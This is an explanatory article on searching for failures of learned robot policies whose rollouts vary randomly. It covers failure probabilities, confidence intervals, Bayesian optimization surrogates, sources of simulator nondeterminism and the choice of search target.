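# Searching for Failures of Stochastic Robot Policies with Noisy, Repeated Rollouts

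## Why one failed rollout does not settle a scenario

Falsification tests a machine by looking for conditions in which it breaks a stated requirement. Engineers use it on machines that sense and act over time, such as autopilots, car transmissions and robots, mostly in simulation, where a crash uses only computing time. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) defines the task as showing that some initial state leads to a violation. One example is enough for that, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every state.

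A learned robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned from demonstrations or trial and error to turn sensor readings into actions. Many such policies choose their actions partly at random. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a policy that draws a sequence of future actions from a probability distribution, has the robot execute the first few, and then draws again. With the same cup in the same place, the gripper may grasp it on one attempt and knock it over on the next. The next section covers other sources of variation, including the physics engine. Classical falsification assumes that repeating a scenario gives the same outcome, and its central notion, the counterexample, depends on that assumption.

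### Falsification with a deterministic simulator

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out the classical falsification problem. The tester chooses x, the test conditions. In the survey, x can be a whole sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Here, x is a scenario, meaning one setting of the conditions the tester controls, such as object positions, lighting, friction and camera pose. The simulator turns x into a trajectory s, the record of the machine's states over the run. The survey assumes that the machine and its environment stay fixed, so x alone determines the trajectory, s = f(x). Falsification means finding an x for which f(x) does not satisfy a given requirement ψ.

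Testing random scenarios wastes most runs when failures are rare, so testers compute a number from each trajectory that measures how far the run stayed from failure. The literature calls this number robustness, or more plainly, it is a safety margin. A negative margin means that the run failed. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes a positive margin as how much one could perturb the trajectory before it broke the requirement.

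Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (2026), which covers a yearly contest between falsification tools, includes a benchmark for a controller that must keep an F-16 above the ground for 15 seconds. The tester picks the initial roll, pitch and yaw. The natural margin is the lowest altitude during the run. Runs with lowest altitudes of 900 feet and 50 feet both pass, but a tester looking for a crash should try initial angles close to those of the 50-foot run.

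For requirements with several parts, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) gives the usual rules: "A and B" takes the smaller margin, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" flips the sign. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022), tests a controller on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. The cart must stay within one unit of the centre, its momentum must stay below 1, and the pole must stay within 9 degrees of vertical, so the margin is the smallest of the three clearances. Degrees and distances are not directly comparable, and Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with the largest numbers can dominate the result unless the tester rescales.

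Given a margin, an optimizer can try to minimise it by proposing scenarios that should push it below zero. This can work much better than blind sampling. One requirement in the contest is that a car with an automatic transmission keep its speed below 120 for 20 seconds. Uniform random sampling found no violating input in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. ForeSee, a tool that steers its search towards low margins, found one in eight of ten attempts, after 473 simulations on average.

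Because f returns the same trajectory whenever it gets the same x, a single negative margin ends the search, and the scenario will remain a counterexample however often it is rerun. Khandait and colleagues had each tool run ten times per requirement, but they did so because most of the search algorithms are random. They also rechecked the inputs that the tools submitted, and when a recheck disagreed with a tool, they looked for a mismatch between the two set-ups. In one case, the failing tests used a throttle angle just under 61.2 degrees, but the export file rounded it to exactly 61.2, which the rules forbid, so the checker rejected the inputs as invalid. With a stochastic policy, two runs of the same scenario can disagree without any such mistake.

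### Failure as a probability

A rollout is one complete run of the policy in one scenario. The failure probability p(x) is the long-run fraction of rollouts in scenario x that fail. The outcome of each rollout is a Bernoulli variable that equals 1 (failure) with probability p(x) and 0 (pass) otherwise. Its mean is p(x) and its variance is p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is zero when p(x) is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when p(x) is 0.5. Classical falsification is the special case in which p(x) is 0 or 1 for every scenario.

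Outside that case, one failure proves only that p(x) is above zero, and one pass proves only that it is below one. A scenario that fails once in a thousand runs can fail on the first try.

Fixing a simulator's seed, the number that determines the whole output of its random number generator, makes f deterministic again if the seed controls all the randomness. But the counterexample is then a scenario together with a seed. Nobody picks the seed when the robot is deployed, and p(x) is the share of seeds on which scenario x fails. A failing pair shows only that p(x) is not zero, which the tester already knew from the failure.

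The value of p(x) also depends on what the tester counts as part of x. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. The test fixes the sensor and action noise levels and draws a new starting state for each episode, so its failure probability averages over starting states. Another tester could just as correctly include the starting state in x and get a separate probability for each one.

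If n rollouts are independent, the number of failures k follows a binomial distribution. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode to make the rollouts independent. The textbook 95% interval for the failure probability is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), where q = k/n is the observed share of failures. For one failure in one rollout, q is 1 and the square root is 0, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. This implies that the scenario always fails, but only because the formula breaks down when q is 0 or 1. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the interval also misses the true value more often than it should at quite large sample sizes.

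The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the failure probability p at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper end is the p at which k or fewer would. With one failure in one rollout, the chance of at least one failure is p itself, so the lower end is 0.025. The chance of one failure or fewer is 1 whatever p is, so the upper end is 1. After seeing the robot fail once, the tester can rule out only failure probabilities below 2.5% at this confidence level.

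If a scenario passes all 20 rollouts and the tester only needs an upper limit on its failure probability p, a one-sided 95% bound is enough. It solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.14, so 20 passes are still compatible with a failure rate of one in eight. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 passes in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Clopper-Pearson intervals cover the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level, but they are wide as a result. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and prefer the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) similarly objects that the bound can require more robot rollouts than necessary. With no failures in 20 rollouts, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 0.168 and the Jeffreys interval at 0.117. The narrower interval helps when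 rollouts are limited, but no choice of interval makes one rollout decisive.

Samples of ordinary size also leave considerable uncertainty. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two policies on a pancake task, one with 15 successes in 18 trials and the other with 11 in 17, and estimates an 11% probability that the lower-scoring policy is the better one. For the higher-scoring policy, which failed 3 times in 18 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate runs from 3.6% to 41%.

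### A population of 1,000 scenarios

In a hypothetical search, a tester has 1,000 scenarios, all equally likely to come up. The policy fails 1% of the time in 940 of them, 30% of the time in 50, and 90% of the time in 10, but the tester does not know which are which. The average failure probability is (940 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 33.4 / 1,000, or 3.34%.

Suppose the tester runs every scenario once. The expected number of failures is 33.4, with 9.4 from the 940 scenarios that have a 1% failure rate, 15 from the 50 with a 30% rate and 9 from the 10 with a 90% rate. About 28% of the expected failures are therefore one-off failures, meaning failures in scenarios where the policy nearly always succeeds. They add up because there are so many such scenarios. A single pass can also be misleading, since 36 of the 60 scenarios that deserve attention are expected to pass.

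A tester who followed the classical rule, drawing scenarios at random and stopping at the first failure, would stop after about 30 rollouts on average. In 28% of such searches, the scenario found would be one that fails in only 1% of rollouts. Still, a scenario from this population that has failed once fails again with probability 0.38 on average, compared with 0.0334 for an untested scenario. One failure is therefore a good reason to rerun the scenario but a poor reason to report it as a defect. The later section on confirmation covers how many reruns to do.

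### The search loop and its model

Drawing scenarios at random is a weak way to search because it ignores what earlier rollouts revealed about similar scenarios. Bayesian optimization uses that information. After a few rollouts in randomly chosen scenarios, the tester fits a surrogate, a fast-to-evaluate statistical model that predicts outcomes in untried scenarios and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The tester then chooses the next scenario using an acquisition rule, a formula that scores the candidates. The tester runs that scenario, adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate, and repeats the process until the rollout budget is used up.

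The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It rests on a kernel k(x, x′), a function that is large when scenarios x and x′ are alike, so that their margins should be close, and near zero when they have nothing to do with each other. Before any rollouts, every scenario has a predicted margin of 0 and the same prior variance. Shahrooei and colleagues treat each observed margin as the scenario's true value plus normally distributed noise of variance σ². After n rollouts with observed margins y, the prediction for scenario x has

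mean: m(x) = k(x) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)ᵀ

where k(x) is the row of kernel values between x and the scenarios already run, K is the table of kernel values among those scenarios, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past margins, in which similar scenarios count for more. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks as rollouts accumulate nearby.

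With one rollout, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance σ² is 0.25, and a rollout in scenario A gives a margin of −0.4. The predicted margin at A is −0.4 / 1.25 = −0.32, which is closer to zero than the observed margin because part of that margin may be noise. The variance at A falls from 1 to 0.2. Scenario B is similar to A, with a kernel value of 0.5 between them, so its predicted margin is −0.16 and its variance is 0.8. Scenario C is unrelated to A, so its predicted margin stays at 0 and its variance at 1.

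A simple acquisition rule subtracts c times the standard deviation, √v(x), from the mean and runs the scenario with the lowest score. With c = 0, it runs A again. With c = 1, it picks B, which scores −1.05, against −1.00 for C and −0.77 for A. With c = 2, it picks C. A larger c makes the search favor unexplored scenarios more strongly over known bad ones. Shahrooei and colleagues instead use entropy search, which picks the rollout that is expected to reduce uncertainty about which scenario has the lowest margin the most.

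All of this depends on the kernel. Elimelech and colleagues complain that testers often choose such assumptions because they are easy to compute with, not because they reflect knowledge of the system. They add that performance can drop sharply when a complicated requirement makes the margin change abruptly between neighbouring scenarios.

### Outcome randomness and model uncertainty

The formulas contain two variances. The variance v(x) measures model uncertainty, or how unsure the tester is about the scenario's true average margin, and it shrinks with more rollouts. The noise variance σ² measures outcome randomness, or how much the margin varies between rollouts of the same scenario, and more rollouts don't reduce it. After twenty rollouts in A, v(A) has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.012, while σ² is still 0.25.

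Suppose those rollouts show that the true average margin in A is +0.3, comfortably on the safe side. With a noise variance of 0.25 the standard deviation is 0.5, and a normal distribution then puts 27% of rollouts below zero. The −0.4 on the first rollout was a real failure, the average margin is positive, and A fails more than one time in four. (Whether the search should aim at the average margin, at p(x) or at something else is a separate choice, which a later section takes up.)

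The algorithm that Shahrooei and colleagues published in 2024 records a counterexample as soon as one rollout returns a negative margin, even though its surrogate allows for noise. This rule is sound in the cart-pole tests of their earlier paper, where each environment setting produces exactly one trajectory. If the policy samples its actions, the same rule would record scenario A as a permanent failure after one failed rollout.

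In the invented population, the next pass-or-fail outcome for a randomly drawn scenario has a variance of 0.0334 × 0.9666 = 0.0323. Knowing every scenario's true p(x) would reduce the average variance to 0.0207, so even unlimited rollouts of every scenario would remove only about 36% of the variance in a single outcome. The remaining variance, p(x)(1 − p(x)), differs between scenarios. It is 0.0099 where p(x) is 1%, 0.21 where it is 30% and 0.09 where it is 90%, whereas the Gaussian process described above uses a single σ² for all scenarios.

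## Measuring how much identical rollouts differ

The number of rollouts a failure search needs depends on how much results vary between repeats of the same scenario, which can only be measured by running some scenarios several times. Setting a random seed fixes some sources of variation but not others, so reruns with the same seed may show none of the variation, all of it, or a confusing part of it.

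### Sources of variation

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot actions. Many VLAs generate their actions by diffusion or the related method of flow matching. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for GR00T-N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia. In training, the developers mix random noise into demonstrated action sequences, and the network learns to undo the mixing. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a sequence of actions remains. The randomness comes from the starting noise, which a seed controls.

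Other policies represent actions as tokens, discrete symbols like the word pieces of a language model, and draw each token from a probability distribution. Testers can control these draws by setting a seed if they run the model themselves, but they may not be able to if it runs on a vendor's servers. A policy that always takes the most probable token makes no random draws.

Arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) can also vary between identical runs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In single precision, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1 if the computer works from left to right, but if it adds −100,000,000 and 1 first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. A GPU adds numbers in parallel threads that may finish in a different order each time, both in the neural network and in the physics engine's sums of contact forces. The differences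 are tiny and rarely matter while an arm moves through free space, but they can decide whether a fingertip catches the rim of a cup. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent them, because no random number generator is involved. Some software may have a deterministic mode that does, though it is often slower.

Rendering can also vary. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises an experiment from *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025), in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, meaning that reruns could disagree. The causes included simulator bugs and the rendering engine, which a seed does not control. Some simulators also deliberately add random noise to camera images, and a seed controls that noise only if the simulator exposes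 the seed.

Timing is harder to hold fixed. A robot's camera, policy and motor controller often run as separate programs that exchange messages, and the operating system schedules when each one runs. An image may therefore reach the policy one control step later in one rollout than in another. Inference delay, the time the network takes to compute an action, has a similar effect because the robot keeps moving during the computation. Setting random seeds doesn't control either source of variation. Many simulators have a synchronous mode, which pauses simulated time until the policy returns an action. This removes much of the variation, but also a delay that the real robot will have.

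*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) uses two systems whose randomness comes from opposite ends of this list. One is an industrial elevator dispatcher that assigns elevators to calls with a randomised search algorithm, inside a deterministic simulator. The other is a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator, where the paper attributes the variation mainly to physics, rounding, image handling, inference time and message delays. Seeding the dispatcher's algorithm should make its tests repeatable, but the robot has no equivalent setting.

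When testing a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. Yang and colleagues tested a humanoid robot 90 times per model on picking up bottles, balls and boxes. They laid a grid over the table, drew each object's grid position and orientation at random, and used the same list of placements for every model. A random seed can reproduce the list, but the person may still place an object slightly off, and the robot's joints and grippers change with use.

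### What a fixed seed buys and what it hides

Fixing seeds makes comparisons fairer. If two policies face the same scenarios with the same random numbers, luck affects both in a similar way and partly cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other. Simulation specialists call this common random numbers. For two outcomes X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Suppose two policies each fail 30% of the time, so each outcome has a variance of 0.21. With independent runs, the difference between the two outcomes has a variance of 0.42. If shared conditions give the outcomes a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.105 and the variance of the difference drops to 0.21, so half as many pairs give the same precision. Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a correlation, however. If one policy draws more random numbers per step than the other, the two soon receive different numbers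 for the same event, unless the tester gives each source of randomness its own generator.

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues fixed both the scene seeds and the noise inside GR00T, then compared models with McNemar's test, which uses only the trials on which two models disagree. If the models are equally good, each should succeed on about half of those trials. Suppose model A alone succeeds on 12 trials and model B alone on 4. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven with a probability of about 0.077, so the evidence that A is better is weak. On 600 simulated kitchen trials, one of the modified models succeeded 69.7% of the time, against 71.7% for the unmodified GR00T. The test gave a p-value of 0.399, so the two-point gap could easily have come from chance.

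If the tester fixes the seed, the search for failures can overfit to it, because each failure depends on both the scenario and the seed. For example, the fixed noise might push the gripper slightly left at the start of every grasp. Cups near the left wall of a cabinet and their neighbours would then fail, and the surrogate would predict failure on the left side with growing confidence. Another seed might push the gripper right, and the failures would move to the right wall. Rerunning the failures doesn't expose the mistake, because the same seed reproduces them all. In the population of 1,000 scenarios, the 9 or so one-off failures expected from a single pass would all look repeatable.

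A tester can avoid most of this by drawing and recording a new seed for every rollout. The search results then reflect the real variation, and the tester can still exactly replay any rollout whose randomness the seed controls. Using the same several seeds for all scenarios is a compromise that keeps some of the benefit of pairing. The search can still overfit to those seeds, though less than it would to a single seed.

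### Driving simulators with the seeds fixed

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured what remains after a tester has fixed everything within reach. They used two open-source simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, and five set-ups:

- CARLA with its own autopilot
- CARLA with Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a classical controller
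- CARLA with Transfuser, a single network that maps sensor data to driving commands
- BeamNG with its own autopilot, in a small town with other cars
- BeamNG with the same autopilot, alone on a single-lane road

They generated 1,000 random scenarios per set-up, except for Transfuser, where they generated 100 because one run took 12 minutes. They ran each scenario ten times. They fixed the seeds they could find, the traffic lights and the types of the other cars, and ran both simulators in synchronous mode. They detected no randomness in the two neural drivers run on their own, so they attribute the remaining variation to the simulators or to the connection between simulator and driver.

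They counted a scenario as hard flaky if its ten runs included both a pass and a fail. Their counts give these shares of scenarios:

| Requirement | CARLA autopilot | Pylot | Transfuser | BeamNG, town | BeamNG, empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6.0% | 1.2% | 40% | 66.9% | 0.9% |
| Keep clear of other cars | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4% | 74.4% | not tested |
| Keep clear of fixed objects | 16.3% | 0% | 0% | 32.8% | not tested |
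| Reach the destination | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% | not tested |

The two BeamNG columns use the same simulator and driver, but the lane-keeping figure rises from 0.9% to 66.9% when the road has junctions and traffic. Noise measured on one family of scenarios is therefore a poor guide to noise on another. Amini and colleagues also conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, but this is less certain because each simulator ran its own autopilot, so either the simulator or the driver could explain the gap.

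Their second measure, soft flakiness, uses the safety margin. For each scenario they subtracted the smallest margin in ten runs from the largest, and called the variation noticeable if it exceeded 5% of the largest such spread in that set-up. Valle and colleagues quote the range from the original paper's introduction, 4% to 68% of tests. The paper's detailed results go up to 98% because they include Transfuser. The 98% is for the distance to the destination, where Transfuser's margins spanned only 0.08 in total, so a change of 0.004 counted as noticeable. No Transfuser scenario passed that requirement in some runs and failed it in others. Soft flakiness near 100% can therefore be harmless, and judging its effect on a search requires knowing how close the margins come to zero.

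The share of hard-flaky scenarios also depends on the number of reruns. A scenario with a 1% failure probability has a 10% chance of producing both outcomes in ten runs and a 39% chance in fifty. In the invented population, the expected share of hard-flaky scenarios for the same policy is 14.5% with ten runs per scenario and 43% with fifty. Studies with different numbers of reruns therefore can't be compared on this measure.

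Two of the researchers watched videos of the reruns of 40 flaky scenarios to check whether most of this variation came from simulator glitches that a tester could throw away. In 28 scenarios, the driving was ordinary but turned out differently between runs. For example, a car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. In 11, a car lost control, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining scenario was physically impossible, with the street disappearing under the car.

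Discarding flaky scenarios is nonetheless an established practice. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky and that its data set leaves them out. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that few other remedies exist. The one it describes is to run a test on several simulators and trust the result more when they agree. Discarding may be sensible when training a classifier on clean labels, but it would be a serious error in a failure search. With ten runs per scenario, it would delete about 49 of the 50 scenarios in the invented population that fail 30% of the time, and 6 or 7 of the 10 that fail 90% of the time.

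Amini and colleagues also ran two versions of a random search, each covering 1,000 scenarios. The first ran each scenario once, and the second ran it ten times and kept the worst margin. With Pylot, the first found 19 scenarios in which the car came too close to another, and the second found 66. In the BeamNG town, lane departures rose from 240 to 669. The second version used ten times as many simulations, so the comparison is uneven. Keeping the worst of ten runs also counts scenarios that fail only once in the ten runs. In the invented population, it would raise the expected number of failing scenarios from 33 to about 148, and 90 of those would have a failure probability of 1%.

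The counts for CARLA's autopilot need more caution. The ten-run search found 645 scenarios that broke the rule about other cars, and the single-run search found none. Yet only 66 of 1,000 scenarios changed verdict on that rule across ten reruns, so most of the 645 should have failed on every run, including the first. The search counts and the rerun figure cannot both come from the same tests and thresholds.

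### Repeated evaluations of robot policies

The clearest measurement for VLAs comes from an appendix in which Yang and colleagues let GR00T's action noise vary and kept everything else fixed. The task was to move an object from a cabinet to a counter in five fixed scenes in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. They ran each scene 10 times, computed the overall success rate, and then repeated the whole experiment 10 times. They did this for two checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training), and again with 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 runs per scene.

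With 10 runs per scene, the later checkpoint's success rate ranged from 12% to 28% across the ten identical experiments, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With 100 runs per scene, it ranged from 19.6% to 22.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The earlier checkpoint succeeded more often, about 38% of the time, and varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points at 10 runs and 0.8 at 100. These standard deviations shrink at roughly the rate expected of independent runs, although Yang and colleagues conclude that more trials cannot fully control the randomness. The obstacle is the number of rollouts required, since at 100 runs per scene the benchmark's eight tasks take 4,000 rollouts per model.

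These standard deviations also show how random the individual scenes are. Because the scenes are fixed, only randomness within them can change the overall success rate. The variance of that rate is the mean of p(1 − p) over the five scenes, divided by the total number of rollouts. Multiplying the variance by the number of rollouts gives a mean p(1 − p) of about 0.02 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.07 for the later one. Both figures are rough because ten repetitions give an imprecise estimate of variance. The earlier checkpoint has a 38% success rate, so a single outcome has a total variance of 0.24, and less than a tenth of that comes from action noise. That would fit two scenes that nearly always succeed and three that nearly always fail. For the later checkpoint, action noise accounts for about 45% of the variance.

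Yang and colleagues remark that the weaker checkpoint varied more. That doesn't have to hold in general, because a policy that failed every time would not vary at all.

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) repeated an entire robustness study. For 400 task set-ups from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, they changed the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motor response and instruction wording, first one at a time and then all together. They ran one rollout per set-up in each condition. An emergent failure is a set-up where the policy succeeds under all six single changes but fails under the combination. A compensated success is one where it fails under at least one single change but succeeds under the combination. For π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, they counted 81 emergent failures and 53 compensated successes at the middle of three severity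 levels. Emergent failures were more common by 7 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 13.5), which suggests that combining changes does extra harm.

They then reran everything for the three policies that act randomly, with the same starting states and changes but a new seed. For π0.5 the counts were 74 and 62, and the effect shrank to −3 points. Since −3 lies well inside the first interval, the two runs are consistent, but a reader who saw only the first would have taken a borderline effect for an established one. A similar effect of +5.5 points for another policy, SmolVLA, also lost statistical significance, while several larger effects remained significant.

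Sawada and Kasahara argue that the separate rates of emergent failures and compensated successes are real because they differed by less than 3 points between the two runs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because luck would also give nearly the same rates in every replication when averaged over 400 set-ups. For example, a set-up might have a 10% chance of failing under every condition, so that the changes have no effect. It would pass all six single changes with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and would count as a compensated success 42% of the time by luck alone. A better test is whether the same set-ups switch again in a replication. Stronger support for their view is that OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which they do not class as random, also had mismatches in up to 27% and 29% of set-ups.

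Robots that a general-purpose language model controls through software tools also perform differently from one rollout to the next. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran such a system 50 times on each of 54 task variants, then drew smaller samples from those 2,700 rollouts. The full set scored 34.59 out of 100. With six rollouts per variant, 95% of the samples scored between 30.65 and 38.51, or about 3.9 points either side of the middle. That is more than the 2.4-point lead in their headline comparison, where their system scored 31.39 and a rival scored 28.97 on a version without depth images, with six rollouts per task. Object layouts also differed between rollouts, so the range probably combines the effect of layout with the variation between identical rollouts.

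### A pilot study before the search

A pilot separates those two things. The tester draws m scenarios at random, runs each one r times with fresh randomness, and divides the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome into two parts:

total variance = variance of p(x) between scenarios + mean of p(x)(1 − p(x))

The first part comes from real differences between scenarios, which a search can exploit, and the second comes from outcome randomness. In the invented population, the first part is 0.0116 and the second is the 0.0207 computed earlier, or 64% of the total.

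Since the true p(x) is unknown, the tester works from the observed share of failures in each scenario, q = k/r:

within = average of q(1 − q) × r/(r − 1)

between = variance of q across scenarios − within/r

The factor r/(r − 1) corrects q(1 − q), which is too small on average when r is small. The subtraction in the second line is needed because the observed shares would differ by chance even if all scenarios were equally risky. With r = 2, the first formula equals half the share of scenarios whose two rollouts disagree.

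Suppose a pilot runs 100 scenarios five times each. Ninety never fail, six fail once, two fail twice, one fails three times and one fails all five times. The estimated within-scenario variance is 0.021. The variance of q, each scenario's observed failure rate, is 0.0181, and subtracting 0.021/5 leaves 0.0139 between scenarios. The estimated within-scenario share of the total variance is therefore 60%, close to the true 64%.

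The estimate is more fragile than that suggests. Without the scenario that failed five times, the estimated share would have been 83%. About 35% of random samples of 100 scenarios from this population contain none of the ten worst. A tester can see this fragility by resampling whole scenarios, with all their repeats, and recomputing the split each time. For a fixed number of rollouts, running more scenarios with fewer repeats usually improves the estimate of between-scenario variation, but estimating within-scenario variation requires at least two repeats.

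The same split works for safety margins, with the variance of the margin in place of q(1 − q), and it gives the noise variance σ² that the surrogate needs. A standard deviation has the same units as the margin, so it does not distort the scale, contrary to the reason Amini and colleagues gave for preferring the range (the largest margin minus the smallest). The range also grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed noise, it averages 1.1 standard deviations with two runs and 3.1 with ten.

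A useful check before the pilot is to run one scenario, preferably one in which the robot touches something, about ten times with every seed fixed. If the recorded trajectories differ, the seeds don't control every source of randomness. The tester can then repeat the runs with only the policy's noise seed varying, and again with all the seeds varying. The increases in variance show roughly how much each source contributes, though the sources can interact, so their contributions may not add up exactly.

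Amini and colleagues built a classifier that predicts from a single run whether a scenario's margin will vary noticeably. In the BeamNG town, every scenario it flagged was flaky, and it caught 93% of the flaky ones. However, they trained it on 1,000 scenarios that had each been run ten times, and they expect to need a new classifier for every pair of simulator and driver. Its predictions also cover only the margin, which can vary widely without changing the verdict, as the Transfuser figures show.

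If the within-scenario variation in the pilot is close to zero, one rollout per scenario is enough and the classical methods apply. If it is large and comes mostly from the simulator's timing or rendering, the easiest improvement may be to switch to synchronous mode or fix the renderer before searching. The tester should keep variation that the deployed robot will also have, such as action noise, because it affects the failure probability they want to know.

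The split also shows how far to trust a scenario's observed failure rate. The share of the variation in q that reflects real differences between scenarios is between/(between + within/r). For the invented population, it is 36% with one rollout per scenario, 74% with five and 85% with ten. These figures are averages over randomly drawn scenarios, but a search soon concentrates on scenarios near the boundary between success and failure, where the variance within a scenario, p(1 − p), is much larger. A tester who can guess where that boundary lies should run a second, smaller pilot there and keep its results out of the population estimate.

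## Choosing the quantity to search for

With a deterministic simulator, the worst scenario is the one with the lowest margin. A stochastic policy gives each scenario a distribution of outcomes, so a search has to rank scenarios by one number that summarizes that distribution. The right number depends on what the tester will do with the failures.

### Six possible targets

Let M be the safety margin of one rollout in scenario x, so p(x) is the probability that M is below zero. Let w(x) be the share of deployment in which scenario x occurs.

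| Target | Formula | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Most failure-prone scenario | the x with the largest p(x) | debugging |
| Failure region | every x with p(x) > τ | debugging, limits on where the robot may work |
| Lowest mean margin | the x with the smallest E[M] | finding scenarios with little room to spare |
| Lowest tail margin | the x with the smallest α-quantile of M, or the smallest average over the worst share α of rollouts | debugging and release decisions when some failures are worse than others |
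| Intermittent failures | every x with a < p(x) < b | collecting training data |
| Average failure rate | Σ w(x) p(x) | release decisions |

An engineer fixing a bug wants to see it happen. A scenario that fails 90% of the time takes 1.1 rollouts on average to show the bug, compared with 100 for one that fails 1% of the time. Five rollouts are usually enough to tell a 90% scenario from a 30% one, since the first fails at least four times with probability 0.92 and the second with probability 0.03. Proving that a scenario is the worst takes far more, because telling 90% from 80% reliably requires about 200 rollouts in each scenario. A search for the highest failure probability also tends to find scenarios that no policy could pass, such as a cup beyond the arm's reach.

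The number of rollouts needed to map a failure region depends on how close the scenarios' failure probabilities are to the threshold τ. If τ is 10%, about 20 rollouts are usually enough to show that a scenario with a 30% failure probability is above it, but one at 12% needs about 1,500. A tester can avoid most of the rollouts by leaving borderline scenarios undecided.

Scenarios in which the policy sometimes succeeds are useful to developers who want training data. The successful rollouts can serve as demonstrations, and the failed ones show what to avoid from the same starting point. If the policy always fails in a scenario, someone has to demonstrate the task by hand. The Q-DEG system, covered in the section on confirmation, has a rule against such scenarios. However, observing both outcomes is weak evidence that a scenario belongs in the useful group. If each of the 1,000 invented scenarios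 were run five times, about 92 would have mixed results, and half of those would have a failure probability of only 1%.

A release decision usually depends on the average failure rate, which is 3.34% in the invented population. Estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 1,240 rollouts in randomly drawn scenarios, and a later section covers methods that need fewer. Considering the average can also change which failures an engineer fixes first. Eliminating all failures in the 10 worst scenarios would lower it to 2.44%, while eliminating those in the 50 scenarios that fail 30% of the time would lower it to 1.84%. If those 50 share one cause, an engineer should probably fix that cause first.

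All of the probability targets require many rollouts when failures are rare. Estimating p with a relative standard error r takes (1 − p)/(p r²) rollouts. For a 10% relative error, that is about 230 rollouts at p = 30% and 9,900 at p = 1%. In *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) give a figure of about a billion for p = 10⁻⁷. They look for the manufacturing design with the lowest failure probability, which is the opposite of failure search. To reduce the number of samples needed, they sample large manufacturing errors more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for this. This method works when the tester knows the distribution of the disturbance and can set its value. That is possible for a policy's starting noise but not for the order in which a GPU finishes its additions.

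### Why the mean margin misleads

Suppose scenario A gives a margin of +1 in 90% of rollouts and −3 in the other 10%. Its mean margin is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6. Scenario B gives +0.2 in every rollout. A search that minimises the mean margin selects B, which never fails, over A, which fails in 10% of rollouts. Extra rollouts don't correct this, because they only make the estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 more precise.

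The Gaussian process in the first section predicts this mean, so a standard Bayesian search targets the wrong quantity unless the tester changes it. The 2022 algorithm by Shahrooei and colleagues returns the scenario with the lowest predicted margin. That causes no problem in their deterministic cart-pole, but here it would return B. B's low mean does suggest that the policy might fail there on a real robot that differs slightly from the simulator, but it doesn't measure how often the policy fails in the scenario as tested.

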